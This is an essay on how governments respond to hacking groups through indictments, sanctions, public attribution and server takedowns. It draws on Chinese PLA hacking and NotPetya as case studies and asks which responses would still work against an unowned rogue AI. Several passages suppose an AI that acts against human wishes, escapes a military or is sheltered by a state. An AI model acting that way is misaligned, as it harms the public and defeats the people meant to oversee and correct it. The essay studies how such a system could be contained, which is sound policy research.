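# Government responses to hacking groups, and which would work against a rogue AI that nobody owns

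## The responses governments use, and a test for sorting them

Intrusion groups are teams that break into other people's computer networks. Some work for governments. Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon are analysts' names for two Chinese campaigns against the United States, the first mainly espionage and the second apparently preparation for sabotaging critical infrastructure. Others work for money, most visibly through ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. Criminal groups often rent their malware (hostile software) to less skilled "affiliates" who do the breaking in, so a group can lose members and carry on. State and criminal groups can overlap. North Korea's Lazarus Group stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, according to *The prosecution gap*, TechTarget's survey of cybercrime enforcement. The UN Security Council estimated that such thefts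 pay for roughly 40% of the country's weapons development.

Governments have responded to hacking groups with criminal charges, sanctions, public accusations and shutdowns of the machines the groups use. They developed nearly all of these responses against human opponents. The Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* (2025), a paper on deterring cyberattacks, quotes Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, who told his 2025 confirmation hearing that "the adversaries executing cyberattacks are human" and concluded that the United States should raise their costs and risks. That premise would not hold for a rogue AI that nobody owns, meaning an AI system that acts against human wishes while no person, company or state directs it, can recall it or answers for it. Some of these responses might still work against such a system, and which ones depends on what each requires of its target.

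### The levers

A lever, here, is any measure a government uses to stop, limit or discourage an intruder.

An indictment is a formal criminal charge against a named person or company. It lets police arrest the accused and prosecutors ask another country to hand them over. An indictment can still go years without leading to an arrest. US prosecutors charged Maksim Yakubets of the Russian group Evil Corp in 2019, with a $5 million reward on offer, but he is apparently still in Moscow.

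A sanctions designation is a government listing that freezes the target's property and forbids others to deal with the target. The United States has listed hundreds of people and entities over hostile cyber activity since 2015. The Stimson Center paper leaves open whether these designations deter anyone, and recommends studying how the effect differs between individuals, companies and states.

Public attribution is an official statement of who carried out an attack. It depends on technical evidence, a legal review and a political decision to speak. Governments hope that exposure will shame the culprit, but so far the countries they have named do not seem to have cut back their attacks much. Attribution does at least show other states what conduct the accuser considers unacceptable.

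Diplomatic pressure ranges from private protests to expelling diplomats. One government presses another about hacking by that government's officers or by criminals it leaves alone. Some Southeast Asian governments prefer to do this quietly, without publicly naming anyone.

Many of these responses rely on deterrence by punishment, which means threatening to penalize the other side only if it does the forbidden thing. Governments can carry out the threat through criminal charges, sanctions or military retaliation.

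In technical disruption, police and their partners shut down servers, cut infected computers off from whoever controls them, or remove the malware. The November 2025 round of Operation Endgame, an international police campaign, took down 1,025 servers. Its targets included botnets, which are networks of infected computers controlled by someone other than their owners.

Infrastructure seizure achieves a similar result through legal process. The authorities take control of the servers, internet domains or accounts that an intruder depends on, usually by court order. They can also freeze stolen money, as the FBI's Recovery Asset Team did with $679 million in 2025 after victims reported frauds quickly enough.

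Persistent engagement is the US doctrine of operating continuously against adversaries in cyberspace instead of waiting to retaliate. The current US strategy, published in March 2026, keeps that emphasis. Its stated aim is to "detect, confront, and defeat cyber adversaries before they breach" American networks, according to ThreatBeat's *New White House cyber strategy calls for aggressively confronting adversaries*.

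Official documents tend not to separate these responses. *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists shaping adversary behaviour as the first of the strategy's six "pillars". Under that heading, the White House (2026) promised offensive cyber operations and incentives for companies to disrupt hostile networks. But disrupting a network and changing someone's conduct are different tasks that require different information. According to a commentary in The Cipher Brief (2026), the strategy never names Russia or China, and nobody can shape an adversary's behaviour without first saying who the adversary is. That requirement holds for persuasion, but much less obviously for shutting down a server.

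### Four steps

One way to sort government responses is to break each into steps. The government has to identify a target, reach it and affect it, and many responses also depend on the target behaving differently afterwards. The test is whether each step requires an accountable adversary, meaning a person, organisation or state that the government can identify, reach and penalise. Sometimes a step requires only an address or a machine.

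| Lever | Identify | Reach | Impose an effect | Change later behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indictment | A named person or company | Arrest, often with another state's help | Trial and prison | The accused, or others like them, must fear a repeat |
| Sanctions designation | A party to list | Banks and exchanges that obey | Frozen property, lost business | The target must want the property or business back |
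| Public attribution | A culprit to name | Publication | Damage to reputation | The culprit must care about reputation |
| Diplomatic pressure | A state | Its government | Worse relations | That government must change its policy |
| Deterrence by punishment | Whoever decides to attack | A threat they receive and understand | None, if the threat works | This is the whole of the effect |
| Technical disruption and infrastructure seizure | A server, domain, account or program | The company that runs it, or direct access | Loss of the machine or account | Not needed, but the intruder may rebuild |
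| Persistent engagement | An adversary's networks and tools | Military or intelligence access | Lost access and lost time | Not needed for any single operation |

Government responses can fall on both sides of the usual division between those that need somebody to blame and those that do not. Prison is the clearest case. It is the standard example of punishment, but it also stops a hacker who has learned nothing, because running a ransomware operation from a cell is difficult. The target of a seizure may be only a machine, but the court order depends on an accountable company that will obey it.

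If a response leaves out the fourth step and nobody changes their mind, its effect lasts only until someone rebuilds. Europol, the EU's police agency, found that criminal markets set up replacement infrastructure within weeks of each takedown, and one industry count of active ransomware groups rose from 98 in 2024 to 138 in 2025. These figures can't show how many groups there would have been without the takedowns, but they suggest that a government has to budget for disrupting human groups repeatedly.

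### When a threat of punishment works

Deterrence is meant to prevent acts that have not happened yet, while compellence is meant to make someone stop what they have already begun. Much of what governments want from hacking groups is compellence. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) lists requirements drawn from the work of Thomas Schelling, the economist who shaped modern thinking about threats. The threat must be clear and credible. It must target something the adversary values, so the government must know what that is. The adversary must also believe that giving way will spare it the punishment.

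The arithmetic is old. The economist Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, took the expected punishment to be, as a first approximation, the probability of punishment times its size: a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine deters like a certain loss of $100. Write G for the gain from an intrusion, p for the probability of punishment and C for its cost to the intruder. An intruder who weighs things this way refrains when

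G < p × C

Suppose a ransomware affiliate expects to clear $50,000 from one break-in and, if caught, would face the same prison term as Deniss Zolotarjovs, a negotiator linked to the ransomware groups Conti, Karakurt and Royal. A US court sentenced Zolotarjovs to eight and a half years in May 2026, after Georgia extradited him. If the affiliate would pay $1 million to avoid each year in prison, C is $8.5 million. Two reports from the Washington think tank Third Way give rough estimates of p. *To Catch a Hacker* estimated that under 1% of incidents reported to the federal government lead to an arrest, and *A Roadmap to Strengthen US Cyber Enforcement* put the figure at 3 in 1,000 for incidents reported to the FBI. Using the second estimate, the expected punishment is 0.003 × $8.5 million, or $25,500. That is about half the gain, so the affiliate goes ahead.

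Doubling either the sentence or the arrest rate would raise the expected punishment to $51,000, just above the $50,000 a break-in brings in. The 3 in 1,000 is a rough estimate of p, since one arrest can account for many break-ins and victims leave many others unreported. The risk also grows with repeated break-ins. Stigler gave the chance of at least one conviction in n offences as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If arrest stands in for conviction, a hundred break-ins at these odds carry a 26% chance of being caught. They would also bring in $5 million, against an expected punishment of about $2.2 million, so a long series of break-ins is still profitable, as a single one is.

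If the affiliate lived in Russia, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, the probability of punishment would be close to zero, and no sentence, however long, would make up for that. Some evidence suggests that intruders reason this way. Ken Bagnall, who runs the security company Silent Push, told TechTarget that attackers choose their victims, and the countries where they place their servers, partly by how hard prosecution would be. He is one executive describing other people's motives, but the pattern of convictions fits his account. The people in prison are mostly affiliates and middle-ranking operators whom US courts could reach, while the alleged leaders remain out of reach.

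The formula so far leaves out the last item on Lonergan's list. Punishment may come even to someone who holds back. Let q be the probability of that. Acting is then worth G − pC and refraining is worth −qC, so the intruder refrains when

G < (p − q) × C

If q is zero, this is the earlier condition. If q equals p, the right-hand side is zero and the threat has no effect, however severe the punishment. Schelling's example was that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if stopping means no shot. An indicted hacker who is safe at home may be in roughly this position, since travelling abroad risks arrest on the old charge whether or not there is another break-in. New charges could still add years to the sentence. But once the first sentence is long enough, the next crime adds little to the punishment, a problem Stigler described for any system that punishes small and large offences equally.

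In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro tested the idea on 1,028 Americans in 2018. Respondents read about an imagined crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to disputed islands. Versions of the scenario differed in China's military strength and in whether it had kept to an earlier settlement with Vietnam. People were more willing to give way when they believed both China's threat and its promise of restraint. Greater Chinese power made the threat more believable and the promise less so, while a record of restraint made the promise more believable. Public responses to an imagined territorial dispute may not show how a ransomware crew would behave, but the finding suggests that a strong government's power to punish can make its assurances harder to believe.

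Deterrence by denial works on the other side of the sum. It discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed. If an attempt costs k and succeeds with probability s, the intruder refrains when

sG − k < (p − q) × C

Better defences lower s and raise k. Once sG is smaller than k, the attempt is not worth making even if nobody could be punished for it. The Stimson Center paper is sceptical that defenders can get that far online. Unlike an army whose assault fails, an intruder who fails loses almost nothing and may learn where the defences are weak. With k near zero, any real chance of success justifies another try.

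That objection is a good one against denial as a way of discouraging people, but weaker against defence itself. A well-patched server also keeps out intruders who would never have been discouraged, which matters a great deal if the intruder is a program and nobody knows what consequences, if any, affect its decisions.

### Degrees of having no owner

"Nobody owns it" can describe several situations, and they leave a government with different things to do.

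In the mildest case, a company has lost control of its own AI system. It knows the system is its own and may hold logs, payment records and a copy of the model, but its instructions no longer have any effect and it cannot recall the system. Governments can still question the company, fine it or order it to help.

An owner may also be unknown. Someone could be directing the system, but an AI with a well-hidden operator may look to its victim exactly like an AI acting alone. Investigators already struggle with this when the hackers are human, because they can name a hacker and still not know whether a state gave the orders. This may be temporary, since good detective work can reveal the owner.

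A system can also keep running after its owner is gone, whether the company dissolved or the person died or abandoned it. This case comes closest to the strict definition, because no investigation will find anyone able to call the system back.

The last case is an AI sheltered by a state. No one directs it, but a government knows the AI is running on its territory and leaves it alone. This AI is only partly unowned, because a government that could cut the power is an adversary that can be held accountable, though perhaps a very uncooperative one.

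In all four situations, a government response could target more than one party. One is the intruder. Members of a human group can go to prison, but whether an AI could meet the deterrence condition at all is an open question. Another is the maker or owner, which may be two parties, since one firm can train a model and another run it.

Governments can also act through intermediaries, the lawful businesses an intruder depends on, such as hosting companies, cloud providers, cryptocurrency exchanges and domain registries. These businesses have offices, licences and bank accounts, and courts can give them orders. This approach works unevenly because criminals spread their servers across countries that do not work together, and some peer-to-peer exchanges barely check who their customers are.

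The fourth party is a harbouring state, one that knowingly lets an intruder operate from its territory. In *Combating Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes Against American Citizens*, a White House executive order of March 2026, President Trump accused foreign regimes of giving criminals "willing or tacit state support" and directed the State Department to put economic and diplomatic pressure on them. International law offers two grounds for holding such a state responsible. The first is that a state answers for a "person or group of persons" acting on its instructions or under its control, which fits badly with an AI that nobody controls. The second is a duty of due diligence, under which a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for internationally wrongful acts against other states. The second looks more promising because it depends on the state's territory and knowledge.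 But some governments question whether the duty applies in cyberspace, and lawyers would first have to settle whether a program acting for no one can commit an internationally wrongful act.

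## The Chinese officers indicted in 2014 and the agreement of 2015

On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department announced criminal charges against five officers in Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military. A grand jury in Pennsylvania accused them of breaking into five companies and a trade union between 2006 and 2014. The department had never before charged a foreign state's officers with this kind of hacking. The alleged thefts tended to coincide with business deals and trade disputes. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, one officer stole pipe designs for Westinghouse's nuclear plants in 2010, while Westinghouse was negotiating with a Chinese state-owned company. Another allegedly took thousands of files from the solar manufacturer SolarWorld in 2012, including confidential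 exchanges with its lawyers about trade litigation.

The United States objected to spying on behalf of companies but treated spying on governments differently. *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020), a study of US charges against state-linked hackers, notes that prosecutors brought no case over the theft of 21.5 million federal workers' records from the Office of Personnel Management. China was the likely culprit, but officials treated the theft as traditional espionage.

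### From the indictment to the agreement

The charges were part of a longer campaign of pressure. In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant had publicly blamed Unit 61398 for years of corporate theft. American officials pressed the complaint until Edward Snowden's leaks about US surveillance weakened their position. China warned that the indictment put cooperation between the two countries at risk. In June 2014 Canadian authorities, at the Americans' request, arrested Su Bin, a Chinese national in the aerospace business. Su had helped military hackers in China find valuable files about the C-17 transport plane and the F-35 fighter. The arrest got much less publicity than the indictment, but later reporting suggested that Chinese officials took it more seriously.

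In April 2015 President Obama signed an executive order creating the US cyber sanctions programme, which allowed the government to freeze the property of anyone engaged in significant malicious cyber activity, including the theft of trade secrets. On 30 August, a few weeks before the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, was due in Washington, the Washington Post reported that the administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals who had benefited from stolen secrets. Fortune (2015) noted that a decision might come within two weeks. The indictment had not touched the companies that used the stolen designs, but sanctions threatened them because they had money and customers abroad.

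The administration never carried out the threat. On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies an advantage. They also promised to answer each other's requests for help with investigations. A high-level group would meet twice a year to review how well each side was responding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. The deal was not legally binding and did not cover military or political espionage.

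The threatened sanctions were probably a better bargaining tool than the indictment. Obama could still withhold the sanctions, so China had something to gain by agreeing, but no deal could make the indicted officers' names secret again.

### What charges can do without a trial

The Justice Department had little prospect of trying the five officers, but charges can have other uses, such as limiting travel. The United States has extradition treaties with more than 100 countries, so an accused hacker who travels risks arrest and extradition. This is likely to matter more to a contractor who hopes for a career abroad than to a serving officer.

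Indictments also expose hackers. Prosecutors must convince a grand jury that there is probable cause and be ready to prove the case at trial, so the published charges tend to contain much more evidence than an ordinary government accusation, sometimes including photographs and chat messages. The charges can help defenders recognise the same intruders elsewhere, and can lead to further exposure. After several governments named Russian military intelligence officers in 2018, the investigative group Bellingcat used car registrations to identify 305 people who appeared to be their colleagues.

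Charges also send a signal to the state behind the hackers, and prosecutors can make that signal stronger or weaker. When they charged three employees of the Chinese company Boyusec in 2017, they did not allege that the state was involved, although outside researchers had linked the company to China's Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence agency. This let Beijing deny any connection. Boyusec disbanded within about a month.

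Finally, charges can prepare the way for other measures. The Treasury imposed sanctions on Iranian hackers after prosecutors charged them over attacks on American banks. *What's the Point of Charging Foreign State-Linked Hackers?* (Hinck and Maurer, 2019) describes how the Commerce Department cut off a Chinese chipmaker's American supplies in 2018, in the same week that prosecutors charged the company with stealing chip designs. Charges can also help police seize the web domains and accounts used in an operation.

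Some of these purposes conflict. If an indictment is public, the accused know to stay at home. If prosecutors keep it sealed, police have a chance to catch them, but the other government doesn't learn of the charges. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught several Russian officers who had come to spy on the chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague, and sent them home. The officers had diplomatic passports, and the United States had no sealed charges ready to support an extradition request.

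### Whether the hacking fell

The best-known evidence on the effect of these events comes from FireEye, the security company that had by then acquired Mandiant. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 72 groups that the company suspected of operating from China or serving Chinese interests. In records from early 2013 to mid-2016, FireEye found 262 cases in which one of these groups had got into a victim's network from outside, 182 of them in American organisations and 80 elsewhere.

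The number of active intrusions began to fall in mid-2014. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016) reported a total decline of 90% over two years. The number dropped further shortly before Xi's visit, which FireEye thought Beijing might have arranged to avoid bad publicity. The decline had begun more than a year before the presidents made their agreement, so the agreement cannot have started it.

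Judging by the dates alone, the indictment could have caused the drop in intrusions that FireEye counted. But FireEye had no comparison group, and several other things had changed at about the same time. Its data covered only its own customers and the victims who called it in. It also counted intrusions of every kind, while the agreement banned only theft for commercial gain. Laura Galante, FireEye's director of threat intelligence, told Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016) that it was difficult to know whether intruders were working for the state or had economic motives.

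There is some reason to trust the direction of the trend, because FireEye sells protection against attacks and had no obvious motive to invent a fall in them. The company cut jobs and lowered its 2016 revenue forecast from at least $780 million to at most $728 million, partly because its work cleaning up after break-ins had shrunk, according to the International Business Times' *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs*.

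But the hacking continued. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. At one American technology company, intruders were gathering files on navigation software, which could have been useful to an army or a competitor.

One rival explanation for the decline is Xi's reform of the armed forces. He had been centralising control of military hacking and campaigning against officials who used state resources for private ends. Unit 61398 was an obvious target for both efforts. The indictment alleged that it had lent an officer to a state-owned company, for which he built a secret database of intelligence on the iron and steel industries. If Xi's reforms stopped officers from doing such work on the side, intrusions would have fallen whatever the Americans did. Intrusions against victims in other countries also fell, which fits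 this explanation fairly well, although a government worried about exposure might also have cut back everywhere.

Or the hackers may have become harder to detect, which would have lowered FireEye's count without any fall in theft. The work may also have been reassigned. The Washington Post reported in November 2015 that China had moved commercial hacking from the military to a civilian agency after the indictments.

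These explanations don't rule out American influence. Keitner's *Attribution by Indictment* cites a 2016 article by Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, who argued that US accusations had helped Xi's centralisation and anti-corruption efforts. On that account, the Americans contributed to the decline mostly by helping a leader who already wanted tighter control.

The lull was short, and by late 2017 American researchers were reporting more theft of trade secrets. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative, the government's trade office, found that intrusions in line with Chinese industrial policy were continuing. That December prosecutors charged two men linked to the Ministry of State Security with a hacking campaign that had lasted about 12 years. The hackers had targeted managed service providers, companies that run computer systems for hundreds of other businesses. The United States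 now formally accused China of breaking the 2015 agreement, and 12 allies issued their own condemnations.

### The argument over whether indictments failed

A week after those charges, Goldsmith and Williams (2018), in *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, called the policy "a magnificent failure". They granted that nobody outside government could see how the charges worked alongside trade measures and secret operations. But they argued that the policy had failed by its stated aims, because a travel ban and some embarrassment for a few officers were tiny penalties compared with commercial gains worth billions of dollars. In terms of the deterrence condition, the charges punished the hackers rather than the country that gained from their work.

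They also thought the charges could do harm. Each indictment publicized a large loss and showed that the United States would do little about it, which might encourage other governments to try the same thing. It also revealed something about American surveillance. Sanctions were a stronger measure, but by the end of 2018 the government had still not imposed any on China for commercial cybertheft. The Treasury Secretary, Steven Mnuchin, had reportedly blocked a proposal to add sanctions to the December charges, for fear of upsetting trade talks.

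Hinck and Maurer replied in 2019 that critics were judging indictments by the wrong standard. They agreed that charges did not harm states enough to make them stop, but argued that charges can still disrupt operations. A contractor may decide that working for an intelligence service is no longer worth the risk, or the service may drop a contractor whose name is public. Hackers who fear identification must also spend more effort hiding. They called this approach "persistent law enforcement" and compared it with policing organised crime, where nobody expects a single prosecution to end the problem.

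That is a reasonable defence of indictments, but it is much weaker than what officials had claimed for them. It is also hard to test because, as Hinck and Maurer acknowledge, little is known about what happened to most of the accused who stayed abroad, so nobody can say how many contractors gave up the work. Better concealment is also an awkward success, because it makes the next intrusion harder to find.

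Arresting and trying indicted hackers can also do harm. China detained the Canadian Michael Kovrig after Canada arrested an executive of the Chinese company Huawei at American request, and Hinck and Maurer expected similar retaliation if the United States arrested a Chinese hacker. Goldsmith warned in May 2014 that proving the case against the five officers in court would mean revealing a good deal about how the United States spies on China.

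The 2015 agreement is still the best result anyone can credit to the indictments. They probably helped produce it, along with Su's arrest and the threat of sanctions. But China gave only a promise, and the United States did not enforce it when the theft resumed.

### The few who were arrested

Hinck and Maurer (2020) made the most systematic study of these cases. They collected every public US case they could find that alleged, or gave reason to suspect, a foreign state's role in hacking or online influence operations. They found 24 cases against 93 foreign nationals. Seven concerned China, seven Iran, six Russia, three Syria and one North Korea. Police had arrested 6% of the accused, or about six people. None of the cases named a high-ranking official, and no American ally had brought similar charges. Hinck and Maurer could describe how the United States used indictments, but not how many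 intrusions the indictments prevented, and they could not include charges that were still sealed.

The people caught abroad were mostly contractors, criminals and other helpers. The list below includes one officer, Xu Yanjun, who was charged with stealing trade secrets by means other than hacking.

| Accused | Where caught | Alleged role | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su Bin | Canada | Guided Chinese military hackers to aircraft files | Pleaded guilty in 2016 |
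| Nima Golestaneh | Turkey | Hacked a Vermont engineering firm | Pleaded guilty; Obama pardoned him as relations eased after the Iran nuclear deal |
| Peter Romar | Germany | Extortion with the pro-government Syrian Electronic Army | Germany extradited him in 2016 |
| Karim Baratov | Canada | Helped Russian intelligence officers hack Yahoo | Received a five-year sentence in 2018 |
| Xu Yanjun | Belgium | Chinese intelligence officer who sought aviation secrets | Belgium extradited him in 2018 |
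| Xu Zewei | Italy | Hacked for China's Ministry of State Security | Italy extradited him in 2026; he pleaded not guilty |

An arrest can come years after the hacking, as it did for Xu Zewei. Prosecutors say Xu worked for a Shanghai company called Powerock and broke into American universities in 2020 to steal COVID-19 research, on the orders of state security officers. They also accuse him of taking part in HAFNIUM, a campaign that exploited flaws in Microsoft's email server software and compromised more than 12,700 American organisations. Italian police arrested Xu in Milan on 3 July 2025. He had flown in from China on holiday with his wife, and says the police have the wrong man, according to The Record.

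Italy handed Xu over on 25 April 2026, despite China's criticism. Two days later Xu appeared in a Houston court on nine counts, the most serious of which carry up to 20 years in prison. According to Cluley (2026), in *Alleged Silk Typhoon hacker extradited to the United States to face charges*, Xu had pleaded not guilty and was in federal detention. The co-defendant, Zhang Yu, was still at large. An FBI official said that other contractors who hack for China "face the same risk". They face some risk, but this arrest depended on Xu taking a holiday in a country willing to extradite him.

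### The four steps, applied to China

In this case investigators had to identify people. They named five officers and could link them to a unit, an army and a government. Investigators could not arrest the officers, but Canadian police could arrest Su and Italian police could arrest Xu Zewei when they were abroad, and Obama could negotiate with Xi in person. The available penalties, such as prison for a contractor or lost business for a company, could also be imposed only on people and institutions.

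The last step, changing later behaviour, depended on a chain of command. Xi could promise restraint because Chinese officers take orders. If the decline came from Xi's own reforms, it still depended on that chain, since a campaign against freelancing works only on people who fear for their careers. If nobody owned an AI, nobody could make such a promise or pass on the order. A state harbouring the AI could still bargain over the machines on its territory, but it could not instruct the AI to stop.

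In March 2021, hundreds of American computers still contained web shells, small programs that the HAFNIUM intruders had left behind to control the machines remotely. In April, the Justice Department also announced a court-authorized operation on hundreds of these computers, according to its *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*. The announcement came three months before the United States formally blamed China and five years before Xu appeared in court.

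## NotPetya: publicly blaming a state for an attack

On 27 June 2017, malware now called NotPetya began destroying data on computers in Ukraine. Within hours it had stopped work at companies around the world. Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia's armed forces in February 2018. Neither government had much prospect of arresting anyone, so the case is a good test of what an accusation can achieve without a trial.

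### How the malware spread

The hackers had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many businesses in Ukraine used for their taxes, and hidden a back door in its updates. They used the back door to install NotPetya on customers' machines. The malware scrambled each computer's files and displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin. This made it look like ordinary ransomware, but its purpose was sabotage, and victims who paid could not get their files back.

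Once inside an office, NotPetya spread by itself. It collected passwords from an infected machine and tried them on others, and it used EternalBlue, a tool leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that exploits a flaw in Windows. Multinational companies often had their Ukrainian offices on the same internal network as the rest of the business, so the malware could spread abroad. It also reached companies in Russia. Nobody had to direct NotPetya after its release, which makes it a little like a rogue AI. But people had built it and chosen when to release it, so other governments could hold them and their commanders responsible.

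Estimates of the damage measure different things. The shipping company Maersk said it had spent up to $300 million replacing tens of thousands of computers and servers, according to Fortune (2018). US prosecutors later put the losses of three victims alone at nearly $1 billion. The White House first spoke of "billions of dollars" in damage, and Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, later confirmed an estimate of more than $10 billion. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites the Slovak security company ESET as saying that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. ESET was probably counting infected machines rather than money, since the largest known losses were at foreign companies.

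### From the attack to the indictment

Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days. The Washington Post reported in January 2018 that the CIA had reached the same conclusion the previous November. Britain publicly blamed Russia on 15 February 2018, the White House followed a few hours later, and Australia, Canada and New Zealand joined them. So the time needed to identify the attacker explains only part of the seven and a half months between the attack and these accusations.

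| Date | Response | Time since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2018 | Britain and the United States blame Russia's military | 7½ months |
| 15 March 2018 | The US Treasury sanctions the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and several of its officers | 8½ months |
| 30 July 2020 | The EU sanctions the GRU centre behind the attack | 3 years and 1 month |
| 15 October 2020 | A US grand jury indicts six GRU officers | 3 years and 3½ months |

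Russia denied responsibility, noting that Russian computers had suffered as well. The White House promised "international consequences". When a reporter asked what these would be, an official answered, "We are not going to forecast our moves," according to Government Executive's *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018). Such a vague threat is hard to weigh against the gains from another attack.

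The American sanctions probably added little. The United States had already sanctioned the GRU in December 2016 for interfering in that year's election, and the agency launched NotPetya six months later.

The indictment was much more specific than the 2018 accusation. It named six officers of Unit 74455, which security researchers call Sandworm, and also covered other attacks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020).

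### How governments decide whom to blame

A public attribution need not name a state. Egloff and Smeets (2021), in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, also count disclosures that trace malicious activity only to a machine or to a specific perpetrator. Finding a server is usually much easier than proving who gave the orders. Investigators compare the malware with older samples and look for servers and habits they have seen before. Governments can add secret intelligence, such as intercepted messages.

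These kinds of evidence can point to different culprits, as they did after an attack on Poland. On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, hackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a power plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating electricity, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team. At the heating plant, security software blocked malware meant to wipe the computers.

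ESET compared this malware with earlier samples and attributed the attack to Sandworm with "medium confidence". CERT Polska looked at the servers and routers the attackers had used and found a strong overlap with a different group, known as Berserk Bear or Static Tundra. The FBI had linked that group to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service, according to Euromaidan Press' *Poland traces December cyberattacks on 30 energy sites to Russian spy agency*. Both findings pointed to Russia, but to different intelligence agencies.

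Britain and the EU's member states formally blamed Centre 16 on 13 July 2026, six and a half months after the attack. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* gave no evidence for blaming the FSB rather than the GRU. It also said 500,000 people could have lost electricity, whereas CERT Polska had described a threat to heating for about that many customers. The UK may have had information that CERT Polska did not publish, but outsiders can't check this.

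Governments have reason to keep their evidence secret, because an intruder who learns how investigators found them can close off that source. The Dutch had an easier choice with the Russian officers they caught in The Hague in 2018. They could publish the men's passports, and even a receipt for a taxi from a GRU barracks to the airport, without giving away much about their surveillance. EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the Right Balance* recommends "reasonable transparency", which leaves governments a lot of discretion. Joint accusations take longer because several governments have to agree on them.

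A state's responsibility for hacking is also a matter of degree. Egloff and Smeets reproduce a ten-step scale by the researcher Jason Healey, which runs from operations a government carries out with its own forces to operations it tries to stop. One category covers parts of a state's cyber forces that are out of control, which might fit an AI that had escaped from a military. Another covers a government that knows about intrusions by others and refuses to act, as a harbouring state does. If an AI had no owner and no state protecting it, investigators might trace the attack to a machine and find nobody behind it.

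### Whether the blame restrained Sandworm

The 2018 accusation doesn't seem to have stopped the unit. The 2020 charges cover attacks up to October 2019, according to Willkie's *DOJ indicts six Russian hackers accused of unleashing NotPetya malware* (2020). One target was the investigation into the Novichok nerve agent poisoning in England, which happened in March 2018, after the accusation. The unit attacked Ukraine's power grid in early and late 2022, according to Help Net Security's *Poland repels data-wiping malware attack on energy systems*. That October it hit logistics companies in Ukraine and Poland with an attack disguised as ransomware.

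Further penalties brought no obvious change either. In July 2025 Britain sanctioned three GRU units, including Sandworm's, and 18 officers (The Kyiv Independent, 2025). Two months later Sandworm wiped data at a Ukrainian grain company, according to ESET research described in *Russian hackers teamed up to wipe data at Ukrainian grain firm* (Antoniuk, 2026). ESET investigated more than 10 destructive incidents in 2025 that it attributed to the group, almost all in Ukraine.

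None of these later attacks spread around the world as NotPetya did. That could be a sign of restraint, and public blame may have contributed to it. But Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 gave Sandworm plenty of reason to concentrate on Ukraine, and the damage NotPetya did to Russian companies was a good reason not to release another worm like it. The known attacks aren't enough to tell which of these reasons mattered.

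Researchers at Columbia University found similar results in a broader study of how public disclosures affected nine hacking groups. Egloff and Smeets quote their conclusion that the disclosures had "unequivocally failed" as attempts at deterrence. The groups did pause their operations, though, which suggests that exposure forced them to spend time changing their tools or methods. Nine groups is a small sample, and a pause in visible activity may partly reflect better hiding.

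Egloff and Smeets argue that public exposure hurts a government that wants a reputation for following the rules, but may help one that wants to show it can break them. In their hypothetical example, the terrorist group ISIS briefly knocks British government websites offline, and a public accusation would only make the group look more dangerous. Edwards and Axelrod (2017) built a mathematical model of blame in which the victim's best response depends partly on how vulnerable the attacker is. Governments would gain nothing from shaming an AI that did not care about its reputation, however sure they were that it was responsible.

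### The case for naming Russia anyway

Sandworm's record gives little reason to think that shaming works, but governments had other reasons to speak, such as justifying penalties. The EU and Britain announced sanctions on the same day that they blamed Centre 16. The EU listed nine people and four organisations, and Britain added 24 names, according to Euronews' *Paris to summon Russia envoy over vast cyber campaign* (2026). But the British announcement, which described GRU commanders, people behind a password-stealing program called Lumma Stealer, and staff of the media company Rybar, did not connect anyone on the list to Centre 16. Still, officials need the name of a person or organisation before they can freeze property.

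Public attribution can also help build a coalition. In 2018 Britain and the United States issued their statements within hours of each other. By 2026 Britain and the EU had announced their first joint package of cyber sanctions. The Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) presents its accusation as a joint one with Poland's EU and NATO allies. Joining in slightly damages each country's relationship with Russia, so it is some evidence that the allies agree about the threat. Governments could form a similar coalition against a rogue AI without finding an owner. They would have to agree on what was attacking them and how to respond, but without an owner they could not agree on whom to punish.

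Egloff and Smeets warn that staying silent is also risky, because other states may come to see an attack as acceptable if nobody objects. But publicity can also lead other states to copy the attacker. Some observers think attention to Russia's online influence campaigns encouraged Iran to expand its own.

On balance, the 2018 attribution was probably worth making. It gave allied governments a public basis for sanctions and made clear that they considered such an indiscriminate attack unacceptable. It seems to have done little political harm, since relations with Russia were already bad. But the benefits came mostly from how the accusing governments dealt with each other and with other states, with little sign that any came from a change at Unit 74455.

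### Warning defenders and clearing suspects

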